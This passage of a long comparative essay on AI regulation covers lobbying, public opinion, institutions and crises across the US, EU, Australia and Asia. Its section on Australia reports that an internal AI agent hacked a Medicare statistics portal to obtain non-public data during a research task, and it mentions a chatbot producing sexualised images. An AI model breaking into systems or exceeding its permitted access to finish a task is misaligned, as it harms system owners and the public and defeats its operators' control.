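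The case only partly supports the interest-based view, because public anger did much to divide the producers. It does suggest looking beyond the companies that make a technology to those that sell or use it. It may also explain why the AI industry cares so much about federal preemption, which would displace state laws. American states have been free to tighten rules on AI, a freedom they lacked on crops. A weak federal law that overrode state rules would recreate the lax, centralized regulation that applied to crops.

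### What companies spend, and what they get

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

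The newer companies account for much of the growth in lobbying spending. According to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft stayed at about $6.5 million and $5 million. All these totals include lobbying on subjects other than AI safety, such as data centres and antitrust.

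The Brussels figures are even vaguer. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, counted at least €381.7 million a year in corporate lobbying of EU institutions, with the digital industry among the biggest spenders. Hürriyet Daily News' *From potato chips to silicon chips* dates this total to 2026, up 7.8 percent on 2025, but Eydlin (2026), in *Ausgaben für Lobbyarbeit in der EU stark gestiegen*, dates it to 2025. The total covers every industry, so it does not measure spending on AI specifically. In October LobbyControl described a large technology-industry campaign to weaken European data protection, with support from Germany and Ireland (Duffy, 2026, *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*). That dispute is related to the AI Act but separate from it.

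Election spending is easier to connect to AI rules. Super PACs are American committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. They put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that need not name their donors.

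The money came from two opposing camps. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state law. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. They fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

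After the primaries, the AI groups mostly avoided close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's network spent the most in such a race, $4.8 million, on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the money on the losing side came from crypto, though, including more than $64 million in Ohio's Senate race.

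The money may have had an effect even where elections were lost. White notes that the main crypto network's power in Congress depends on lawmakers being afraid of it, and a threat can work without being carried out. Small donations to candidates who are sure to win can also buy goodwill. Neither effect is visible in election results, so the evidence would have to come from how legislators vote.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a stricter test for regulatory capture. Industry influence counts only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. A critic has to show that the policy would have been different without industry pressure and that the public is worse off as a result, and neither can be established from spending totals.

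Political donations sometimes come too late to explain a policy promise. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to revoke the federal duties on frontier models, and President Trump did so in January 2025. Campaign Legal Center links AI companies' donations after the November 2024 election to "clear 'returns'" from the Trump administration. Those donations came after the promise, although they may have influenced later decisions.

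Industry also suffered a clear defeat in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Lancieri and colleagues saw the ban as serving the industry's commercial interests, and the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* describes a late campaign against it before the vote. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, which suits companies that want light rules, but most bills fail whether or not anybody lobbies against them.

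### France, Germany and Italy in 2023

A dispute over the EU's AI Act is better evidence that home industry can change a government's position. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to require developers of all foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models, to assess and reduce their models' risks. By October negotiators were moving towards tiered rules, with the strictest duties for the most powerful models. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed such binding duties. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first, and argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

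France and Germany each had a rising AI company at the time. Mistral was founded in Paris that spring, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was already working on its behalf. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, announced a funding round of more than $500 million that November.

On 1 November, all three governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Less than three weeks later they were opposing binding duties on those same models. Their public assessment of the risk had not changed in between, so it cannot explain their opposition. Home industry is a likelier reason for France and Germany, but a weaker one for Italy, which had no comparable company.

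France, Germany and Italy asked for leniency for all developers, which looks more like an attempt to keep Europe attractive for AI development than like protectionism in the usual sense. A government that wanted to handicap American developers would have asked for strict duties with an exemption for smaller European ones.

The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The December deal kept binding duties, backed by fines. It also kept the tiers, but those had been under discussion before the governments objected, so they can't be attributed to the campaign. The governments came closer to getting their way on the code of practice and on an exemption from some documentation duties for openly released models that pose no systemic risk, though negotiators might have agreed to both anyway. Lancieri and colleagues write that Mistral "partially" succeeded in pulling EU regulators towards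 private goals, which seems about right.

### Developers that ask for rules

Some of the largest developers have asked governments to regulate them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful models, and Anthropic funds a campaign for stronger safeguards. This seems to count against the view that companies get the rules they want and want as few as possible.

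The usual reply is that large companies may want "predation by regulation", since a costly rule hurts their smaller rivals more. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators, and America's 2010 banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the business. If complying with an AI rule costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales and 40 percent for one with $50 million. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warns that AI safety rules could also hurt smaller companies more.

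The reply fits a licensing system like the one Altman described much better than it fits the laws legislators have passed. California's main duties and the EU's strictest ones apply only above thresholds of revenue or computing power, so Anthropic and OpenAI have to meet them but a start-up below the thresholds does not. This makes the laws poor barriers to entry. They could still slow down a fast-growing rival, or favour a company that already runs the required tests and would like its competitors to pay for them too.

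A company's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence about its motives. Anthropic's leaders may want regulation because they think the danger is grave, because it would help their business, or both. Support for a rule that costs a company more than it costs its rivals would be stronger evidence.

Leading the Future is also asking for a kind of regulation, a single national rulebook. Yandle describes a similar case, in which London's weavers secured a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to match the London standard.

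### Countries that do not fit

Evidence from more countries could show how widely interests shape AI rules. Kumar and colleagues coded 24 AI policy documents from 2018 to 2025 and sorted governments into five models: rights-based in the EU, market-driven in the United States, state-centred in China, developmental in India, and a hybrid in Australia, Japan and Singapore. They conclude that long-established political and economic institutions account for the differences. However, they chose institutional categories for the coding, so it is unsurprising that they found institutional differences. With so few governments and five models, many other national differences would fit the results equally well.

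Comparing the strictness of rules with the location of producers is a more direct test, and the results are mixed. The United States fits the view at the federal level, but California has binding duties even though most of the leading American developers are based there. China also has strong developers, and it places some of the world's strictest controls on the content their products give the public. China fits if the ruling party's interest in political control counts as a national interest, but under a definition that broad, nearly every strict rule serves some interest.

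Japan and Singapore pose the opposite problem for this view. Neither is home to a leading frontier developer, so strict rules would mostly burden foreign companies. Yet Japan's AI law has no fines, and Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks. Both may be competing for investment, and Singapore may also worry that companies would leave such a small market. That worry is a less convincing explanation for Japan, which has a large market.

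Each of these explanations is plausible, but they are hard to test together. If producing countries are lenient to keep their companies and importing countries are lenient to attract new ones, strict rules need a separate explanation. The EU imports most of its advanced AI, wants more investment and faces heavy lobbying from American companies, yet it has the strictest duties on frontier models.

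## The view that public attitudes and institutions decide

The EU's rules may be stricter because European voters want more protection than Americans do. Voters on both sides may instead want much the same thing but have to get it through different courts, parties and constitutions.

### Are Europeans more cautious?

People often stereotype Americans as bold about technology and Europeans as nervous about it. In *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe*, Weber and Ancker (2010) reviewed surveys and experiments from many countries to see whether the evidence supports such differences. They divide a decision to take a risk into three parts: the return a person expects, how large the risk seems, and how much risk the person will accept for that return. They find that countries differ mostly in how large the risk seems.

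In one experiment, people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland judged how risky some financial investments were and said what they would pay for them. The Chinese saw the least risk and offered the most, while the Americans saw the most risk and offered the least. The Germans were closer to the Chinese than to the Americans. After accounting for perceived risk, the researchers found no national difference in attitude toward it.

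The researchers proposed that people take more financial risks if family and friends can help them after a loss. In a later experiment, Chinese participants were more willing than Americans to take risks with money, but not with academic or medical choices, where relatives cannot absorb the loss. Caution about shares is therefore a poor predictor of caution about AI.

Psychologists who study how people perceive technological risks usually ask how much dread a hazard provokes and how unfamiliar it seems. Both qualities shaped perceptions in countries as different as France, Japan and the Soviet Union, but judgements of particular hazards often depended on local events. Shortly after a public campaign about heroin, students in Hong Kong rated illegal drugs as more dangerous than Americans did. Americans thought high-tech hazards were the most serious, while Hungarians worried more about familiar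 ones such as driving.

This evidence doesn't establish a stable difference between Americans and Europeans. Many of the studies compared Americans with Chinese people or with people from a single European country, and the participants were often students. Weber and Ancker leave the link between differences in perception and differences in precaution to further research. They also point out that the usual explanation for European distrust of genetically modified crops, that the crops seem unnatural, doesn't explain why they don't seem unnatural to Americans.

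### What seven publics want from AI rules

Better evidence on AI comes from a survey by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Lundgren and Tallberg assigned these features at random, which let them estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

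People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these differences were about a quarter as large.

| Country | Support for regulating AI, from 1 to 7 | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international | Duties on frontier models |
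|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Governments | International | None in statute |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Governments | International | EU AI Act |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference | No federal duty; California requires plans and reports |
| China | 5.59 | No significant preference | Governments | National | Checks before release, mostly on content |

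Respondents in the three other countries also preferred safety, although Indians did so only modestly. China's high score for general support may partly reflect how people there use rating scales, since they rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach is the least in line with public opinion, including opinion in the United States. They describe it as favouring innovation, self-regulation and national flexibility. That description is fair for federal policy but leaves out state policy. The EU's approach comes closest to what people said they wanted, though Germany was the only EU country in the survey.

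Respondents also didn't have to choose between safety and a cheaper product, a job or a lead over China, so their answers show whether they favor the proposals but not how much they would give up for them. Inattention is less of a concern, because excluding the roughly 39 percent of respondents who failed a demanding attention check hardly changed the results.

Germans and Americans thus give similar answers but live under different rules. Similar attitudes cannot by themselves explain different rules, so the difference must arise somewhere between what voters want and what legislators do.

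### How similar voters can get different rules

Salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote, may explain why countries with the same public opinion adopt different AI rules. Suppose that in each of two countries, 70 percent of voters favour a strict AI rule and 30 percent oppose it. In the first country, a tenth of each group would change their vote over the issue, so a party that backs the rule gains 7 percent of voters and loses 3 percent. In the second, a tenth of the opponents would change their vote, but only a fiftieth of the supporters would. A party that backs the rule there gains 1.4 percent and loses 3 percent, so it drops the rule.

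Partisan sorting could have a similar effect. If one party's leaders oppose AI rules, supporters who like the rules may still vote for that party because they care more about taxes or immigration. Over time, they may also adopt their leaders' view. The survey gives little sign that this had happened by late 2025, because people on the left and the right had similar preferences about AI. But Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology by views on inequality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, which would miss a split between Democrats and Republicans that did not follow those views.

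Legislators may also listen to some voters more than others. People with high education, high incomes and professional jobs had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety than people with none of these advantages, but an 8.6-point stronger preference for government over firms. Legislators who followed them would put less weight on safety but also leave less to companies, and that is not Washington's approach. The gap is also pooled across all seven countries, so it cannot explain why the United States differs from Europe.

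### Vogel's causes and the problem of dates

Vogel believed that a transatlantic shift occurred around 1990, and salience was central to his explanation. He writes in The Regulatory Review that "alarm bells" about unacceptable risks had rung more often and more loudly in Europe since about 1990, while Americans had grown more satisfied with the rules they had. The random sample casts doubt on how general that shift was, but the causes he proposed could still apply to AI.

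He also points to political leaders' preferences. Republican presidents had once backed major environmental laws, but from the mid-1990s congressional Republicans strongly opposed new federal ones. In 1995, as Republicans took control of Congress, the EU admitted Austria, Finland and Sweden, which had strong environmental policies, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard*. European conservatives did not oppose such rules on principle.

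His last cause is the test that a new rule has to pass. American procedures increasingly guarded against restricting things that turn out to be safe. European governments had been embarrassed by failing to restrict harmful things, and the precautionary principle let them act while the science was still uncertain.

The reviewer in LSE's *Book Review* (2012) thought Vogel's cases were well researched, but was not always persuaded that public opinion and policymakers' preferences explained them. Wiener and colleagues at Duke objected more sharply to the third cause, pointing out that American presidents required economic analysis of major rules at least a decade before 1990. President Reagan signed the best-known order on 17 February 1981, according to OMB's *Additional Procedures Concerning OIRA Reviews Under Executive Order Nos. 12291 and 12498* (1986). It required agencies to estimate a rule's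 costs, benefits and net benefits, and to explain why they had rejected cheaper alternatives (Environmental Law Reporter, 1981).

In the random sample, the United States became more precautionary relative to Europe in the 1980s. If such analysis restrains regulators, the country should have become less precautionary. The EU introduced its own impact assessments in 2001, yet it adopted its most ambitious chemicals law in 2006.

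Vogel can reply that his third cause includes how much scientific proof officials and courts demand, not just cost-benefit analysis. This reply works only if those demands rose around 1990.

After criticism from Wiener and the political scientist R. Daniel Kelemen, Vogel added differences between party systems to his list. In a country with only two large parties, one party can block national legislation for years, while European governments are often coalitions. But the United States also had two large parties before 1990, so its party system cannot explain a later change unless one of the parties changed too.

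That difficulty matters less for AI, because the question is why countries differ at one time. Even so, the parties in government do not reliably predict AI rules. The Greens were part of the German government that joined France and Italy in opposing binding duties on general-purpose models in 2023. Republican-governed Texas has banned social scoring by public bodies.

Leaders' preferences fit the American case better, since the federal duties on frontier models ended with a change of government. But those preferences also need explaining. A president may oppose a rule because he thinks the risk is small or because his donors dislike the cost.

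### Courts, states and ministries

American regulation also relies unusually heavily on lawyers. Robert Kagan, a scholar of law and politics, calls this "adversarial legalism", which he describes in an interview for The Regulatory Review's *Regulation in a Litigious State* as making policy and settling disputes through legal contests dominated by the parties and their lawyers. Officials and judges in continental Europe have more control over the process. The Regulatory Review's *Kagan the Comparativist* (2013) lists features of the American system, including complex rules, strong sanctions, frequent court review of officials' decisions and divided political authority. Melnick writes in *The Politics of Benefit-Cost Analysis* that independent courts and an energetic legislature reinforce the pattern.

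AI law follows a similar division. Lölfing (2026), a lawyer who compares the two systems, traces the AI Act to product safety, fundamental rights and harmonising the European market. American AI law combines state laws, enforcement by sector and voluntary standards, and mostly aims to protect consumers.

The EU's legal powers help explain this. It has broad authority to set common rules for products sold in its single market, so it can pass a law that treats AI systems as products. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, so the AI Act excludes defence.

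Still, neither side always uses the same method. The United States is known for lawsuits, but in the 1960s it had a stricter system than Britain for approving medicines before sale. It had tightened that system in 1962, after the thalidomide scandal. Vogel (2003) reports in *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States* that companies introduced nearly four times as many new medicines in Britain as in the United States during that decade.

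When Congress is deadlocked, American campaigners can turn to the states. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that three states have built what looks like a coordinated system. California's law covers transparency, New York's adds an oversight office, and Illinois's adds audits. According to the paper, these laws together move American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act. They resemble the Act more in outline than in substance, because California largely lets developers decide how much risk to accept.

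States can do this only while federal law permits it, and the Trump administration has sought to preempt them. Federalism could therefore produce fairly strict or very light rules, depending on who controls Congress and the White House.

China's internet regulator can issue binding measures without a legislative vote. It published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. Central control helps explain how China could require labels on AI content before Europe did. But it does not explain why the regulator used this power mainly to regulate content, when it could have issued rules on biological misuse just as quickly.

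### Is a regulatory style an explanation?

Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style*, group many of these differences under the idea of style. In political science, a policy style is a government's habitual way of making and carrying out decisions, and a regulatory style is its habitual way of regulating. The paper contrasts governments that anticipate risks with those that wait for them to appear, and a single comprehensive law with separate rules for each sector.

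By their account, the EU tries to anticipate how AI's risks will develop and imposes comprehensive rules. The United States legislates one sector at a time or when a specific risk is clearly present. An earlier conference version, *A Question of (Regulatory) Style*, considers four kinds of explanation for the difference: competition between "digital empires", pressure groups, attitudes to risk, and the structure of federalism in each jurisdiction.

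They conclude that the American approach is "more stringent in practice" because governments can enforce it more easily. They also think it leaves more room for learning, since states can copy what works elsewhere and avoid what fails.

The claim about stringency is plausible for hiring software, where Illinois's ban already applies and Europe's duties have been postponed. It is much less convincing for frontier models, since California's law may be easy to enforce partly because it requires less.

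The claim about learning also needs qualifying. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) points to parts of the AI Act that let regulators learn as they go, such as codes of practice and "sandboxes", where companies test systems under supervision. The paper calls the Act potentially one of the most adaptive European laws on digital technology. The EU did adapt the Act in July 2026, but it had to pass another regulation to do so.

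A deeper objection is that a country's regulatory style may describe the difference in AI rules without explaining it. If the evidence that the United States tends to wait is that it waited to regulate AI, that tendency cannot also explain the delay. To explain AI rules, a style has to be visible in earlier decisions and predict later ones.

The earlier decisions offer little support for this view. Across the hundred hazards, neither side consistently acted first. Vogel argued in 1986 that countries had distinct national styles of regulation, but he later found that Europe had adopted much of what he had called the American style. Since these styles can change within a few decades, they need to be explained themselves.

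There are exceptions in AI regulation too. The United States ordered safety reporting for frontier models in 2023, before any catastrophe and before the EU had an AI law. The EU was later to act on sexual deepfakes, banning the tools seven years after Virginia made such images a specific offence.

This view is more useful when it points to particular institutions than when it only describes America as reactive. One such explanation is that it is hard to get Congress to act, so the states act on the harms their own voters complain about. Researchers could test this by checking whether states with more complaints legislate sooner. Two of the four explanations that Harcourt and colleagues consider, federalism and pressure groups, can be tested in this way.

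### Form, speed and strictness

Institutions seem to explain the kind of rule a country adopts better than they explain how strict it is. A 1985 study of chemicals, which Vogel cites, found that the United States, Britain, France and West Germany had "similar records" in controlling suspected causes of cancer. Their procedures were very different. American regulators worked in the open, under pressure from campaigners and companies, while European officials settled more matters privately with industry.

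The same study contains exceptions in which the United States was stricter. British and American officials reviewed the same research on two pesticides, aldrin and dieldrin. The Americans concluded that both caused cancer and later banned most uses, while the British saw no cancer risk and imposed no restrictions. Open procedures may have made it harder for American officials to dismiss the evidence. But the United States still has powerful courts and organised campaigners, and its federal rules on frontier models are now the lighter ones. Because these institutions have coexisted with both strict and lax rules, they cannot determine which a country will choose.

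*Unleashing Innovation, Leashing Responsibility*, a Stanford working paper, uses software to compare the wording of the AI Act with that of recent American executive orders, and reports that they differ profoundly in structure and concepts. Part of that difference must come from the type of document, since a statute and presidential instructions to officials would read differently even if both sides wanted the same thing.

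The choice between a statute and an order also affects how long a rule lasts. A president acting alone can revoke an order, whereas changing the AI Act takes the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Two governments could start with equally strict duties and have very different ones after one election.

Free speech law is the clearest case of an institution directly affecting how strict AI rules are. American courts can strike down restrictions on what people publish, as a federal judge did with California's laws on election deepfakes. A state may therefore have to settle for a weaker rule even if its voters want a ban. This constraint is much weaker for safety tests on frontier models, so it cannot explain the gap between European and US federal law on those tests.

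Britain's failure so far to pass a frontier-model law is hard to explain by either public attitudes or institutions. Its public was among the most supportive of putting safety first, and a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the laws it wants. Britain has no state governments to block such a law, and a hostile second chamber could not block it for long.

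## The view that crises and borrowing decide, one risk at a time

Britain may have no law on frontier models because nothing has gone wrong there badly enough to force one. The Duke researchers who compared the hundred hazards favour this kind of explanation. They think policy on each risk depends on the crises it has caused and on the people and institutions that handle it. Governments also copy each other's laws.

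Wiener (2003), in *Convergence, Divergence, and Complexity in US and European Risk Regulation*, calls borrowing between legal systems "hybridization". He describes each system as a web of agencies, courts and legislatures, any of which may take an idea from abroad and apply it to a different problem. Two systems can therefore become more alike on one risk while becoming less alike on another. In 1990, for example, the United States created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide. The EU, which had been sceptical of such markets, opened one for carbon dioxide in 2005.

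### Blood donors and airports

*Whose Precaution After All?* (Wiener, 2003) includes terrorism and mad cow disease in blood among the risks on which the United States was the more precautionary side. In both cases, the strict rules followed a disaster.

In the early 1980s, the FDA and American blood banks were slow to exclude donors at high risk of AIDS, while scientists still disagreed about whether blood could carry it. HIV infected about half of the country's haemophiliacs and more than 12,000 transfusion recipients. In 1995 an Institute of Medicine inquiry criticised the FDA for its caution about imposing restrictions. In 1999, before anyone had documented a case of mad cow disease spreading through a transfusion, the FDA restricted donations from people who had lived in Britain. In 2002 it cut the permitted stay from six months to three. British officials reported the first probable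 transmission by transfusion in December 2003.

The memory of HIV probably made the FDA stricter. But France had its own scandal over HIV-contaminated blood and still refused to exclude the same donors. A defender of this view can say that different officials made the French decision, but that could explain a difference between any two countries.

Before September 2001, American airlines hired private companies to screen passengers, who could carry knives with blades shorter than four inches. A White House commission had recommended tighter airport security in 1997, and another commission proposed a homeland security agency in early 2001. Hijackers then killed nearly 3,000 people, and within 45 days Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance powers. In November, Congress put the federal government in charge of screening passengers and required all checked bags to be screened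 for explosives by the end of 2002.

An attack is also evidence about the risk, so rules based on assessed risk would also have tightened afterward. But official assessors had already warned of the danger, and Congress acted on most of their advice only after the attack.

### How Europe came to ban deepfake tools

European legislators knew about sexual deepfakes for years before they banned the tools that make them. In September 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude pictures of more than twenty girls. Negotiators were still working on the AI Act, but they only required deepfakes to be labelled. A 2024 directive gave member states until June 2027 to criminalize sharing sexual deepfakes. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to postpone and simplify duties, but did not propose banning the tools.

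A few weeks later, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress women and children in photographs and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and the Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026.

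By the end of March, the European Parliament and the member states had each added a ban to their version of the amendment. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendment through Parliament, argued for banning such apps, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary for the research project ALFIE. The ban became law in July and took effect in December.

The wording of the ban fits the case of Grok, a general chatbot, because it covers general image generators whose providers lack reasonable safeguards as well as apps designed to undress people. A law written with Almendralejo in mind could have covered only the undressing apps.

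Without the Grok scandal, the EU would probably not have banned "nudification" tools in 2026, because the Commission had not proposed it. The EU might well have banned them later, since the idea was already circulating: Britain announced plans for a ban in December 2025, before the scandal reached its height. The scandal also broke while European legislators happened to be amending the AI Act, largely because companies wanted more time to comply. If it had broken that August, they would have needed a new bill.

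### The Medicare breach in Australia

Much of Australia's plan to regulate AI came before OpenAI's Medicare breach, according to documents tabled in parliament and set out in order in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The plan at first looks like an even clearer case of a crisis producing regulation because of how it was announced. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the measures as the government's response to the breach.

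| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into a Medicare statistics portal | No one in government |
| 15 July | The prime minister announces mandatory AI standards | No one in government |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | OpenAI; the agency notices the email a day later |
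| 18 September | The government opens a consultation that includes incident reporting | OpenAI and Services Australia |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | Senior officials |
| 24 September | Newspapers carry experts' calls for urgent regulation | The public |
| 10 November | The government announces the regulator and its powers | The public |

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. The company sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public.

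Australian AI policy changed direction twice between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, according to Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*. By December 2025 it preferred voluntary guidance and narrow changes to existing laws, as Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) explains. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a single mandatory framework and a bill in early 2027.

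In the July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese concentrated on the power and water that data centres use and on artists' control of their work. He also warned that legislating for every possible risk would cost the country investment. His reasons had little to do with rogue agents. The official notice of the September consultation, PM&C's *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026), lists energy, water, skills and community engagement among its topics, but not model safety.

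The consultation did cover safety, though. The reporter cmwlsn wrote in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (2026) that he was pleasantly surprised to find arrangements for frontier models in it. Companies training large models in Australia would have to meet binding safety and security baselines and report certain incidents, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). The prime minister's office learned of the breach a day after the consultation opened, so the breach almost certainly did not prompt these proposals.

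Without the breach, Australia would probably still have proposed mandatory standards and incident reporting, but the breach seems to have made its plans stricter and broader. In November the government added the regulator, its penalties and independent checks of models. It also accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident, including one to consider reforming criminal law, possibly by creating an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The September proposals, by contrast, applied to training inside Australia, so they might not have covered an agent that an American company ran from abroad.

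The breach also changed the politics. The government had been courting investment from AI companies, and its earlier technology rules had already angered the US government. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, said in The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) that ministers had apparently decided that public concern outweighed any American backlash. The bill will not reach parliament until 2027, and the government could still weaken it before then.

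### Rules that travel

Borrowing is easiest to see when laws share a detail that lawmakers were unlikely to have chosen independently. California, New York and South Korea all use the threshold of 10^26 computing operations from the revoked American order, though no risk assessment shows that danger begins at that number. EU negotiators settled on a lower threshold of their own within weeks of the order.

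Risk tiers have spread from Europe. South Korea's category of "high-impact" AI covers many of the uses on the EU's high-risk list, including hiring, lending and health care. Vietnam's AI law of December 2025 sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, and Brazil's Senate approved a bill with similar tiers in 2024. South Korea combined the European tiers with the American threshold, the kind of mixture Wiener's model predicts.

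Governments also borrow from companies. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous model abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon wrote their own. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks like these. In July 2025, the EU's code of practice made a safety framework part of its route to legal compliance, and two months later California required large developers to publish one. Australia's November proposals also include regular disclosures about safety frameworks.

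This kind of borrowing is hard to separate from industry influence. A law modelled on what the leading companies already do costs them little, and legislators may have chosen it for that reason or because nobody else had written a usable template.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that the EU can set global standards without negotiating with anyone, a process she named the Brussels effect in 2012. Companies may apply European rules to their products everywhere, or foreign governments may copy those rules into their own laws.

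Bradford gives five conditions under which companies follow European rules worldwide. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make strict ones. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to European consumers. Making a separate version for Europe must also be impractical or too expensive for the company.

Only the last condition is doubtful for AI. Training a frontier model costs so much that developers rarely train a separate one for Europe, so a duty that changes how they train or secure a model should help people everywhere. But developers can easily change what they release in each country. Meta withheld its image-reading Llama models from Europe in 2024. When Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added an age check for Italians and gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their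 data in training. During the Grok scandal, X said it would block some kinds of image only in countries where they were illegal.

The evidence that other governments copy the EU is also mixed. South Korea and Vietnam fit the theory. Japan chose a law without fines, and Australia had dropped its proposed guardrails for high-risk AI by the end of 2025. The EU has since postponed many of the high-risk duties that other countries were expected to copy.

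Small markets can also set examples. Albanese says more than 20 countries have adopted or are adopting age limits for social media, and he credits Australia's ban for under-16s. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is even partly right, a rule can spread even when it comes from a small market.

### Can this view predict anything?

A critic can object that this view explains every rule after the fact but predicts almost none, since nearly every law comes after some incident and resembles some earlier law. Suppose newsworthy AI incidents happen at random, once every two months on average. The chance of at least one in the six months before any given law is then 1 − e^−3, or about 95 percent, even if no legislator had heard of the incident.

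Defenders of this view can reply that it does predict a pattern, which is that rules will vary more within countries than between them. Wiener points out that differences among American states, among EU members and among agencies can exceed the supposed difference between the United States and the EU. Frontier-model rules fit this pattern, since California has binding duties and most American states have none, a gap arguably as wide as the one between California and the EU.

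The twelve AI hazards scored earlier also fit this view. In December 2026, Europe was slightly stricter on average, but it was stricter on only seven of the hazards, and the United States was stricter on the other five.

This defence counters theories of national character but not the interest-based view. Different industries care about different hazards, so lobbying would also produce a mix of strict and lax rules within each country.

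Researchers could test this view better by listing serious incidents before looking at any laws, then checking whether the affected countries soon tightened their rules on the same hazard. They would have to include cases like Almendralejo, where the EU passed up an early chance to ban the tools. They could also check whether each new rule fits the details of the incident, as the deepfake ban fits the Grok incident, and compare the rule's wording with older foreign laws.

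### Catastrophes that give no warning

If governments regulate mainly after incidents, they will neglect dangers that give no warning. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, contrasts this problem with the tragedy of the commons, in which many people deplete a resource they share. Societies can learn from experience to protect a fishery, but they cannot learn that way to prevent a catastrophe that is extremely rare or that would destroy them.

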